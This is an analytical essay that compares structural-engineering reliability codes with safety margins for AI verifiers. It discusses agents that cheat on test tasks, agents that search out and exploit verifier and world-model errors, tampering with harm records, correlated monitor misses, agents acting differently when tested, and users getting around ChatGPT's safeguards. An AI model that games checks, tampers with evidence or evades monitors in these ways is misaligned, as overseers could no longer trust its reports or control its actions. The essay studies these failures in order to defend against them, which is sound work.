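The estimate for buildings, from Ren, is lower than the notional rate for a single steel member, as one would expect if hidden reserves were large. American bridges, however, fail at about seventy times the notional rate for a girder. This comparison makes the code look worse than it is, because engineers designed most of those bridges before the code existed, and because over half of recorded American bridge failures come from floods and other effects of water rather than from overloaded girders. Still, nobody could have told from the notional rates alone that bridges would fail more often than their notional rate and buildings less often.

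Ditlevsen (1983), in *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, proposed that engineers report two numbers instead of one. The first is a theoretical failure probability that ignores gross errors, and the second measures how prone the structure is to failing because of them. Ditlevsen was reacting to suggestions that engineers merge calculated probabilities with judgements about error, for instance using fuzzy sets, a mathematics of vague categories. The two numbers are independent variables in this scheme, and a designer has to attend to both.

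The scheme carries over to AI quite easily. The theoretical number would be the verifier's bound on harm, and the other number would reflect the chance that someone wrote the wrong specification, that the verifier has a bug, or that a hurried operator switched it off. Lowering α improves only the bound. Estimating proneness to error doesn't require a record of catastrophes. Ren surveyed the Dutch construction sector to find which working conditions matter most, used structured expert judgement to estimate how much they raise the chance of a mistake, and fed the results into a reliability model of a floor slab. AI developers could try something similar for their own procedures.

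### The bridge-collapse figures

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also uses bridges to show how much a deeper theory can improve safety. According to the paper, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The older figure comes from a footnote in *The Great Bridge*, David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge. A blog post, *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020), reproduces it. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". He doesn't say in the footnote that the fallen bridges were built in the same decade. His leading example, the railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, was eleven years old when it fell in 1876. If McCullough divided the decade's collapses by the number of new bridges,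 the one-in-four figure is not a failure rate. The rate among all standing bridges would have been well below 25%, because most of the older ones were still up.

Even the figure of forty is rough. It may come from the engineer Vose, who wrote in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887) that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. McCullough gives about two hundred collapses for the whole of the 1880s, or about twenty a year, half of Vose's rate.

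The modern figure is better supported. The observed rate in the table is one failure per 4,700 bridges a year, or 0.21% per decade, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval gives 0.37% per decade. But the records behind it do not show that better theory made the rate this low. No construction period stands out as more prone to failure, and changes in design specifications do not appear to have reduced the failure rate much. These records begin long after the 1870s, so they cannot rule out a large earlier improvement.

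Vose blamed bad bridges on dishonest builders, who sold cheap bridges to ignorant officials, and on the lack of inspection. Engineers of the time had enough theory, in Vose's view, because working out the size of each part from the load on a bridge was simple arithmetic. Vose thought five minutes of competent inspection would have been enough to condemn hundreds of the highway bridges then in use. In reliability theory, these are gross errors. To prevent them, Vose wanted public inspection, with officials personally accountable for the bridges in their charge.

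### A target needs a shared convention

Calibration to existing practice has a further difficulty, which Ditlevsen returned to in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997). He called such calibration apparently the only practicable and politically reasonable way to choose a target. But the reliability of existing structures depends on the format of the calculation, meaning the rules engineers have agreed to calculate by. Structures that all have the same reliability under one format have different reliabilities under another.

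The choice of distribution illustrates how large such differences can be. The earlier worked example, with a mean load of 1, a mean resistance of 2.20 and normal distributions for both, gave a β of 4.04. Suppose the committee instead describes the load with a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly maxima, and keeps its mean and standard deviation. The chance that the load exceeds a high value r is then close to exp(−(r − u)/b), where u = 0.910 and b = 0.156. Averaging over the normal resistance gives

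P_f ≈ exp(−(μ_R − u)/b + σ_R²/(2b²)) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴

β drops to 3.2. The failure probability is about 25 times as high as before, for exactly the same beam. A few decades of load measurements might not settle which distribution is right, since the two differ most in the far tail.

Ditlevsen found a similar sensitivity in how expensive a collapse would have to be for the target reliability to be the economically best choice. Two formats that were about equally justifiable gave answers that differed by several orders of magnitude. As a pragmatic solution, Ditlevsen proposed that the profession standardise one format as the reference and use a principle of prudence in choosing it.

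An AI committee could also adopt a convention, most naturally for the prior on the true theory, which largely determines α in the Bayesian bound. If a theory's prior is halved for every binary digit in its description, the prior depends on the language used to write the theory down. If the true theory needs 20 more digits in one language than in another, its prior is about a million times smaller in the first language, and so is the largest α that the theorem allows. Fixing the language would make two verifiers comparable, but it would not show that either is safe. Structural engineers relied on things outside the calculation to show safety.

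### What the codes had to start from

Structural engineers had measurements to work from. Galambos thought they could put numbers on the variation in materials and on ordinary and wind loads, but that flaws in fabrication and construction would have to remain partly a matter of judgement. AI developers can also measure a good deal, such as how often an agent ignores an instruction in a test or how often a monitor notices. But while an engineer can use mechanics to predict how a beam will behave if its steel is 10% weaker than usual, AI developers have no comparable theory for working out an agent's probability of causing a catastrophe from its test results. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover the capabilities of large models only after training, and that the models' behaviour varies with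 prompts and fine-tuning.

Codes also cover many similar structures, whose failures are mostly separate events. One AI model may run in millions of copies, but the copies share their weaknesses, and a prompt that defeats one will probably defeat the rest. A million runs of one model may therefore contain much less independent evidence than a million buildings. Offshore wind farms have a milder version of this problem, because a single hurricane can load every turbine at once. The National Academies say that risk analysis for wind farms must include this correlation, whereas most codes consider individual structures.

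The hardest thing to replace is a practice that society had already accepted. The lack of complaints that Galambos appealed to was real evidence about safety. In a country with ten million buildings, a collapse probability of 10⁻⁵ a year means about a hundred collapses every year. If the practice were a hundred times worse, about ten thousand buildings would collapse every year, and the public would notice. There is no such signal for a catastrophe that happens at most once, since even a system with a 1% chance of causing it each year would probably get through its first ten years without doing so.

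Collapses had already shaped the building practice that committees fitted β to, even though the committees didn't use collapse counts. Teichgräber describes how the builders of Gothic churches often needed several attempts before a design stayed up. In 1875, after repeated bridge disasters, the American Society of Civil Engineers appointed a committee on how to avert them. According to Vose, one of its recommendations was that short city bridges carry at least 100 pounds per square foot. Failures had removed many bad rules long before anyone calculated a reliability index for the rules that remained. Catastrophes have not removed bad rules for AI in this way, and nobody should want them to.

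The offshore platforms are the best evidence for the opposing view, since their engineers calibrated to a practice only about twelve years old. They could do so partly because the 1967 guidance followed steel design methods already used on land. A young technology can apparently borrow an accepted practice from an older one that faces enough of the same dangers.

### Borrowing a comparator

AI developers already try to borrow in this way. Lee and colleagues describe arguments that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is an existing human or automated system. They consider it a weakness that nobody formally certified many of these baselines. Lack of certification doesn't by itself rule out a baseline, because nobody had certified the failure probability of American steel buildings in 1972 either. It matters more whether the baseline has faced the relevant harm for long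 enough that people would know if it were bad. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Officials have long done this work, and audits and appeals can expose their mistakes, so a committee could reasonably calibrate the AI system to their record.

For catastrophic misuse, the usual baseline is much less informative. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model reaches the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels if it substantially increases the risk compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks. Society tolerates textbooks, but nobody knows the probability that someone will use them to cause a catastrophe, so a finding that a model adds 10% to this risk can't be turned into a β.

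Comparing each model with its predecessor can also let small increases in risk accumulate. If testers can't detect increases smaller than 10%, twenty releases could all pass the comparison while the risk grows almost sevenfold.

### Records of lesser failures

There are records of smaller AI failures. OpenAI has published accounts of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates at which AI agents cheat on test tasks.

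A list of incidents, like Vose's forty bridges, gives only a count. Turning it into a rate requires knowing how many times the agents ran and what share of the misbehaviour anyone noticed. Incidents are still useful for deciding what the world model should contain. If an agent has ever obtained access it should not have had, a world model in which this cannot happen is wrong, whatever its α.

Cheating rates come from a known number of trials, so they can support a calibration in the full sense. A committee could choose a target cheating rate, run the agents under several monitor settings, and keep the setting that comes closest to the target. The result would hold for cheating on tasks like those in the tests. Structural engineers have a similar category, which Galambos calls unserviceability, that includes floors that sag or vibrate annoyingly. Engineers can set a sound limit on sagging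 from records of sagging floors, but they can infer little about collapse from those records unless they can calculate how sagging leads to it.

The missing figure for AI is the probability that a small failure grows into a catastrophe. Suppose that an agent cheats in 1% of a million runs, or 10,000 cases, and that each case has a probability q of ending in catastrophe. To keep the total probability of catastrophe below 10⁻⁵, the target used earlier for a million actions, q must be below one in a billion. Even if all 10,000 cases turn out to be harmless, they are too few to confirm that q is that small.

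The value of q can also change when the cheating rate changes. Developers can most easily train away the kinds of cheating they detect, which may not be the dangerous kinds. Such training could halve how often an agent cheats without changing its chance of causing a catastrophe, which would double q.

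## Does calibration hold when an agent, not nature, chooses the load?

Training can change which errors an AI system makes, and a system that plans can also choose its actions according to where its checks are weak. Structural calibration rules this out from the start. Vrouwenvelder gives, as the first assumption of the partial factor method, that strength and loads are independent random variables with known distributions. For each possible strength r, the analyst multiplies the chance that the beam has that strength by the chance that the load exceeds it, and adds up the products:

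P_f = ∫ f_R(r) P(S > r) dr

Here f_R is the probability density of the resistance. The formula works only if a heavy load is no more likely to land on a weak beam than on a strong one.

In the earlier worked example, with a mean load of 1 and a mean resistance of 2.20, the failure probability was 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose a town has 1,000 such beams, and a saboteur can find the weakest and put an ordinary load on it. The weakest of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so its strength is about 1.49. Its chance of failure is about 1%, roughly four hundred times the calculated figure, although the distributions of strength and load have not changed. If the saboteur can also choose the size of the load, the distribution of loads no longer matters. This is why Vrouwenvelder sets vandalism and terrorism aside.

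Even an AI system that isn't hostile has the same effect if it searches for actions that earn a high reward and pass the check.

### How search finds rare errors

Suppose that a verifier wrongly passes 1 in 100,000 candidate actions because its world model is mistaken about them. One action chosen at random carries a small risk. If a system considers N independent candidates, the chance that they include at least one such error is

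1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^N

This is 1% for 1,000 candidates, 63% for 100,000 and 99.995% for a million.

The system still has to choose the error once it has found it. If the actions the verifier wrongly passes earn no more than the others, the system is no more likely to choose them, and its risk stays at 1 in 100,000 however long it searches. But if the error permits something profitable that the verifier would normally block, the system will tend to rank it first, and the risk approaches 63%. The second case matters more because a verifier is there to stop actions the system has a reason to take. Bengio and colleagues built their exploding bandit on the same principle.

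Real candidates are not independent because many will be near-copies of each other, so the search will be less effective than the formula suggests. But it can become far more effective if the system learns from the verifier's outputs. Suppose a weakness appears only when 17 yes-or-no choices are all set correctly, which is one combination in 131,072. Blind search would need about 65,000 attempts on average. If the verifier returns a numerical bound that drops a little with each correct choice, the system can settle the choices one at a time in fewer than 20 attempts. A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" provides much less information.

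A larger safety margin helps against blind search, and we can use reliability theory to calculate how much larger it has to be. Suppose that the model's errors in estimating danger are normally distributed and that a committee adds a margin of 3.8 standard deviations, the same number as the Eurocode target. About 7 in 100,000 actions will have an error larger than the margin, so a set of 100,000 candidates almost certainly contains one. To reduce the chance that the set contains any such action to 7 in 100,000, the committee has to raise the margin to about 6.05 standard deviations. That is only 60% more, which looks tolerable.

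However, the result depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. If the chance of an error falls only with the cube of its size, the margin must grow 46-fold instead. The committee also needs to know the number of candidates. It could count them for a system that lists its options before acting. But a system may have done most of its searching during training, through millions of small adjustments that nobody could convert into a number of independent attempts.

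### The error rate of an optimised policy

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a simple formula for allowing for mistakes in a world model. Take a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and suppose that a proof shows it meets its safety specification for n steps according to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

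(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an ε of one in a million and 1,000 steps, this is 99.9%.

The formula is correct if ε describes the steps that this policy takes. But developers would probably estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with ordinary behaviour, and a policy optimised against the model may spend much of its time where the predictions are wrong. If ε is 1% in those situations, the guarantee for the same 1,000 steps drops from 99.9% to 0.004%. The paper discusses Goodhart's law as a similar problem with safety specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching once a system optimises for it. A model's prediction of harm can fail in the same way.

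Robotics offers some measurements, because researchers increasingly train robots inside learned world models to save time on real machines. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. Each model received a sequence of actions and generated a video of the result. The researchers compared the path of the robot's grippers in the video with their path in a simulator that executed the same actions. Some of the 1,750 sequences came from demonstrations, and the rest departed from them, for example through small changes to expert actions or actions proposed by a learned policy. The departures increased the error in all six models, by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres on a measure that also penalises badly distorted videos. An ε estimated from demonstrations alone would therefore have been too low for a policy that was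 still exploring.

Errors are most dangerous when they make bad actions look good. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, for instance by making the robot let go too early or grip too weakly, and ran the altered sequences to see which ones failed. A model fine-tuned on the standard data rated about 80% of 484 failing sequences as likely successes. A planner using this model would find such errors with little searching. When the researchers added their altered sequences to the training data, the share fell to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. The improvement carried over unevenly to kinds of alteration left out of training, which are the kinds that optimisation would favour most.

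On another group of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated over 99% of successes as failures. Xu and colleagues therefore insist on measuring how well a model separates good actions from bad ones, as well as how optimistic it is. Greenblatt made the same point about safe and dangerous code.

These figures show how wrong the models are before anyone optimises against them. *WoVR* (2026), which presents a method for training robots in imagined sequences, describes how small errors build up over a long sequence until the model shows success where the real robot would fail. Reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards that false success. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), in extreme cases agents find sequences that earn unrealistically high rewards in the model but fail when a real robot executes them.

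The survey concludes that the value of a world model can't be judged separately from the learning method built on it. So ε depends on both the world model and the optimiser. A committee that had measured ε for one agent would have to measure it again for a stronger one, even if the world model stayed the same, whereas snow records remain valid when roof design methods improve.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

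Risk analysts have argued over whether they can treat a planning opponent like a natural hazard. The United States Department of Homeland Security calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They saw no fundamental difference between estimating these probabilities from current knowledge and doing the same for natural or engineered systems.

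Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an attacker may react to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking could avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The third attack would then become the most likely, and the top two would have a probability of zero.

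Secrecy would not solve the problem, because an attacker can also learn things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so a conventional analysis recommends defending against B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand that B would fail will switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths that follow from their figures.

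| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the situations the attacker might be in and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that is the light defence, whose worst-case expected loss is 144,000. However, choosing it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything. Like the Bayesian harm bound, the method can also fail if the list omits the true situation, and an attacker may have thought of a third attack.

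They also show how past success rates can mislead, using invented data.

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the well-trained attackers mostly chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and pushes attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed. A verifier's record could mislead in the same way if the most capable agents had mostly attempted one kind of action and weaker agents another.

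Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for what only the attackers know, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's doubt about scale remains. A real defender faces thousands of targets and can't list everything an attacker might learn about them.

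Brown and Cox object specifically to assigning a fixed probability to the attacker's choice. They use probabilities throughout their own example and accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared the two approaches on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Modelling the attacker's decisions breaks that judgement into parts and shows how the risk changes with the defence.

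An AI safety committee could follow this advice by modelling the agent's search instead of assuming a fixed frequency of dangerous actions. It would have an advantage over counterterrorism analysts, because developers can run the agent thousands of times and see what it proposes. However, an agent that can tell a test from real use may search differently when it is being tested.

### Designing for the loss of a member

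Structural engineers can deal with attacks without estimating how likely an attack is. Vrouwenvelder divides a collapse into three stages: something happens to the structure, it causes local damage, and the damage spreads. Robustness requirements concern the last stage and are meant to keep local damage from growing into total collapse "regardless its origin", whether that is a bomb, a lorry or an unnoticed mistake. In a common check, the engineer removes one column from the calculation, sees whether the remaining frame can still carry the load, and repeats this for other columns.

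The check replaces an assumption about probability with one about the attacker's capability. A building that can survive the loss of any one column may still fall if someone removes two. Vrouwenvelder suggests that a reasonable estimate of the pattern and probability of the initial damage could allow robustness to be handled by ordinary optimisation again, but the analyst lacks such an estimate for deliberate damage.

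Brown and Cox apply the same reasoning to infrastructure. They argue that whether a terrorist attacks a substation matters less than whether the attack leads to a blackout like the one in the northeastern United States in 2003. They want planners to work out where extra capacity would best keep the system running after the worst attack an adversary could carry out.

For the AI system that proposes switching plans for a grid, a robustness check would assume that the verifier wrongly approves the single most damaging plan. Engineers would then ask whether automatic cut-outs and spare lines could keep the rest of the grid running. The choice of α then matters less, because safety no longer depends entirely on catching every bad plan. This works only if no single plan can also disable the cut-outs, which is easier to guarantee for a physical switch than for software that the AI system can access.

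Backups also have to fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the usual calculation for redundant parts. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and they miss them independently, both miss only one in a million. A search through 10,000 dangerous candidates then has about a 1% chance of finding one that passes both. But if the monitors were trained on similar data, half of what gets past the first might also get past the second. Both would then miss one in 2,000, and the same search would succeed more than 99% of the time.

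### Reducing the pressure on the model

Developers can try to give the system less reason to search, instead of making the model withstand any amount of search. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires safety specifications to be completely satisfiable, to relieve optimisation pressure. If the specification is that a temperature stays below 50, a system that keeps it at 40 gains nothing by finding a way to lower it to 20.

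That removes the incentive to exploit the specification itself, but the task can also create pressure to exploit the model's errors. A system that maximises profit within a safety limit benefits from every profitable action that the model wrongly counts as safe, even if the limit is easy to meet. The task would also have to be one that can be fully completed, such as filling a given set of orders by Friday, and the system would have to stop searching once it had an adequate plan.

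A related proposal, quantilisation, limits selection directly. The system draws plans from some ordinary source, such as imitation of human planners, and chooses at random from the best 1%. If the verifier wrongly passes 1 in 100,000 ordinary plans, those errors can make up at most 1 in 1,000 of the top 1%, even if all of them rank there. So selection can raise the error rate by a factor of 100 at most. This suits calibration unusually well, because a committee could measure the error rate on ordinary plans and know the most that selection could raise it. But the limit applies only to a single choice of a whole plan. If the system makes a new selection at each step, each one could raise the rate by another factor of 100, so after three steps the limit is a factor of a million. The system also gives up any plan much better than the ordinary source would produce.

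Robotics researchers limit search by shortening the imagined sequences. *WoVR* starts them near the decisive moments of a task, so the model has fewer steps in which to make errors. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends choosing sequence length carefully, using uncertain predictions conservatively, collecting new real data and testing policies on physical equipment. The last two are practical when a failure does little damage, such as dropping a cup, but for catastrophic harm developers would have to rely on the first two.

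These limits apply to search that the developers control, but people outside the company can search as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

### Worst-case bounds and their loopholes

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be wrong in particular cases, and an agent's search picks out those cases. A bound that holds in every case, like the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, would avoid this problem. An agent that searches through a billion actions won't find one whose risk the bound understates unless the whole guarantee has failed, and more searching doesn't make that failure more likely.

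*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests something similar for the people in a world model. The model can list a set of things each person might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every combination, so nobody has to estimate how likely a person is to attack. But a set wide enough to include a determined saboteur may leave few actions the verifier can approve.

An agent could also tamper with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions, except that one concerns whether harm has occurred and the other whether someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the theories. After the first successful tampering, new data will tend to favour the theory about records, since the system sees only the records. A small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the credible set until then. If tampering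 also counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the verifier can reject the first attempt. It must do so then, because later evidence may favour the wrong theory.

The guarantee applies to the exact bound, not to a neural network's estimate of it. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to correct conservatively for the network's errors and ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". If developers know only the network's average error rate, the earlier calculation about rare errors and long searches applies again. They could search for loopholes and retrain the network on each one they find, much as Xu and colleagues did with failed robot actions. That would lower the error rate, but a more capable agent might still find loopholes that the developers' search had missed.

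## Does a calibrated margin survive a change in conditions?

Conditions can change even when no agent is searching for loopholes, and a margin calibrated for the old conditions may then be too small. The beam in the first worked example had a mean load of 1, a mean resistance of 2.20 and a β of 4.04. Suppose that the mean load rises by 20% while its coefficient of variation stays at 0.20. Its standard deviation rises from 0.200 to 0.240, and

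β = (2.20 − 1.20) / √(0.220² + 0.240²) ≈ 3.07

The failure probability is now about 1.1 × 10⁻³, roughly forty times as high as before. Rounding the sensitivity factors had left enough surplus for a rise of just under 5% before β fell below the target of 3.8. If the load also becomes more variable, with V rising to 0.30, β drops to 2.37 and about nine beams in a thousand fail.

Engineers can correct this once they know about it. The committee raises the load factor from 1.53 to 1.84, which makes new beams 20% stronger and returns their β to 4.04, but beams already in place keep their old strength.

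A higher load factor doesn't help when a structure can fail in a way the calculation leaves out. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that wind will make the beam vibrate until it breaks, and nobody has thought of this. Doubling the beam's strength against ordinary loads makes the calculated failure probability practically zero, but the real one is still one in a thousand.

An AI system that plans switching for an electrical grid could face both problems. A hotter summer warms every line, and engineers can allow for that with a lower temperature limit. But a plan might keep every line cool and still make the generators swing against each other. No temperature limit will prevent these swings if the world model doesn't include them.

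### Bridges that outgrew their design rules

Sibly and Walker found this pattern in a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents. They concluded that several famous bridges had fallen even though their engineers had made them as strong as accepted methods required. According to Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, they blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". In early bridges of a given type, some effect matters so little that designers can ignore it. Later designers build longer and lighter versions, and the effect grows until it brings one down.

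The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which collapsed in 1940, is the best-known case. Its main span was more than half a mile long and 72 times its width, over twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the older bridge. Henry Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) notes that the Tacoma Narrows bridge fell in a wind of only 42 miles per hour. Suspension bridge designers of the time did not consider the aerodynamic effect that destroyed it, and the investigation found that the design followed accepted practice.

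Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy a suspension bridge. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied bridges that the wind had wrecked and added diagonal stays to hold the deck still. The stays worked so well that later designers thought them redundant and left them out. By the late 1930s several slender bridges were moving unexpectedly in the wind, but engineers didn't recognise the danger in time.

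The good record of similar designs can lead an inspector to approve a weak one. In 1846 a British inspector passed the Dee Bridge although he disliked its iron girders, and he all but admitted that his reason was that so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. The bridge collapsed the next year. Committees that calibrate to existing practice reason in much the same way.

Testing can miss a new effect too. Before the Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge in Paris, opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. It still swayed on opening day, as did London's Millennium Bridge a year later. Designers had not considered the small sideways push of each footstep. Once a bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

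Sibly and Walker's cases are a selection of dramatic failures, so they don't show how often an extended design fails. Engineers have also extended cable-stayed bridges well beyond the early examples, and the cables have often vibrated alarmingly. They added dampers, and no collapse had occurred when Brady wrote, more than a decade after some had expected one. In that case engineers saw the new behaviour in time to fix it.

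### How codes keep up

Codes limit the damage partly by stating where they apply. The part of the Eurocodes on wind covers buildings up to 300 metres high and bridges with no span over 200 metres, according to iTeh's *CEN/TC 250/SC 1/WG 1*, a catalogue of the committee's standards. The main span at Tacoma Narrows was about four times the bridge limit, so an engineer designing it today could not simply look up the wind load and apply the usual factor.

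Codes also change as evidence accumulates. ASCE 7, the American load standard, is revised every six years, according to the International Code Council. Its 2022 edition replaced the old snow rule, which multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that this single factor gave inconsistent safety because rare extremes are further above the 50-year load in some climates than in others. With more than 40 additional years of snow data, the committee could calculate the load for each place from the target reliability. The revision used past records to correct differences in safety between places.

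A changing climate makes those records less useful. In June 2025, more than 50 engineers, climate scientists and officials from 14 countries met in Copenhagen and agreed on a statement, published by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety. *Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025) warns that structures designed now will most likely not meet society's expectations near the end of their service lives, and acknowledges that experts know very little about how the changes will appear. The participants set up a four-year task force, with an international standard or addendum due by the third year and proposals for the Eurocodes by the end of the fourth.

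Canada's 2025 model building code is its first to include projected future climate values, according to ClimateData.ca. The new values assume 2.5°C of global warming. CHBA's *National Model Code Committee on Climatic Data*, a meeting brief from the Canadian home builders' association, reports that the committee calibrated them to keep the risk comparable with the previous data. But the 2.5°C is a chosen scenario, and the committee can't measure its probability the way it could measure the scatter of past snowfalls. A companion guide, ClimateData.ca's *Introducing Future Building Design Values*, describes a "minimax" rule for choosing a design value over a system's service life, whether that value is historical or projected.

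### What the harm bound covers

Engineers can at least treat climate change as external to their structures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations itself, so developers should assume distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was fitted and those in which it is used. In their example, a self-driving car completes a million test miles without help from its test driver, but this result may no longer apply if people later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

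The Bayesian harm bound allows for some shifts of this kind, because a theory can describe a changing world. For example, one theory might be that drivers become 1% more aggressive every month. If that theory is true and has a prior above zero, the guarantee holds throughout the change.

A calibrated margin fails if none of the system's theories describes the change. Suppose the system considers only two theories, a constant 0.1% chance of harm per action and a constant 1% chance. The true chance starts at 0.1% and jumps to 20%. Even with both theories in the credible set, the highest forecast is 1%, and no value of α can raise it. New data will favour the 1% theory, but only because it is less wrong than the other. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure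 of how badly a theory predicts the data. The theory that is closest on the data as a whole can still be badly wrong about harm.

A developer might try to fix this by adding theories of sudden change. Suppose there are a million of them with equal priors, each with a different step at which the world turns dangerous. The theory with the right date has a prior of one in a million, so α must be below a millionth of δ. But until the danger arrives, every theory with a later date fits the data equally well. The theory in which danger begins at the next step therefore always has a posterior of at least about one in a million, which is enough to put it in the credible set. As a result, some theory in the credible set forecasts disaster at every step, and the verifier blocks every action that would be dangerous in the changed world.

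Structural engineers avoid this problem because they have reasons to rule out most changes. Physics and climate records make a 20% rise in snow loads next winter far more plausible than a tenfold rise. An AI committee would need comparable knowledge about which changes to expect, and choosing a smaller α would not provide it.

### Calibrating a filter on unsafe examples

Robotics researchers have another method, which doesn't require a true theory. They put a safety filter between a robot's planner and its motors. The filter scores each proposed action for danger and switches to a backup policy when the score exceeds a threshold. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set this threshold by conformal calibration. They score n unsafe actions that were not used in training. To accept at most a share δ of unsafe actions, they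 set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

With 99 unsafe actions and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The probability that a new unsafe action scores below it is at most 5%, even if the scoring system is poor. The procedure resembles reliability-based calibration because the developer chooses a target and the data determine the setting. However, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples. A δ of 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999, which a developer could collect for dropped blocks but not for catastrophes.

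The guarantee also requires the new action to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If the scores of unsafe actions follow a normal distribution and new conditions make those actions look safer by one standard deviation, the filter accepts about 26% of them instead of 5%.

A filter with a poor scoring system has to refuse more safe actions to compensate for scoring errors. Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this refusal the world model itself makes unavoidable. They group similar situations and actions into cells and calculate the fraction of safe examples that are in a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that fraction of safe examples to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, they compared three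 ways of using the safety labels. A separate encoder, trained only to recognise danger, mixed safe and unsafe cases least. At the same δ, its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the planner reached the most goals with it.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A filter can also treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained several networks to predict what a robot's world model would do next. Where the networks' predictions differ widely, their filter, UNISafe, treats the world model as unreliable and steers the robot away. They tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

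| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

A filter that also avoided unfamiliar situations had a third fewer failures than one that avoided only known dangers, but it overrode the robot at 38% of steps instead of 7%. Conformal calibration set the threshold for disagreement. In a simpler driving task, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a slightly looser one.

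However, the formal guarantee limits only false alarms. Seo and colleagues had only familiar data for calibration, so they could bound how often the filter would flag a familiar situation as new, but not how often it would fail to flag a new one.

Later work shows that such misses happen. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used kind of world model on four simulated movement tasks. When the model predicted forward from unfamiliar states, its predictions tended to drift back towards situations like those in its training data. The networks then agreed with one another again, even as the predicted sequence moved further from reality. The model could also overestimate rewards.

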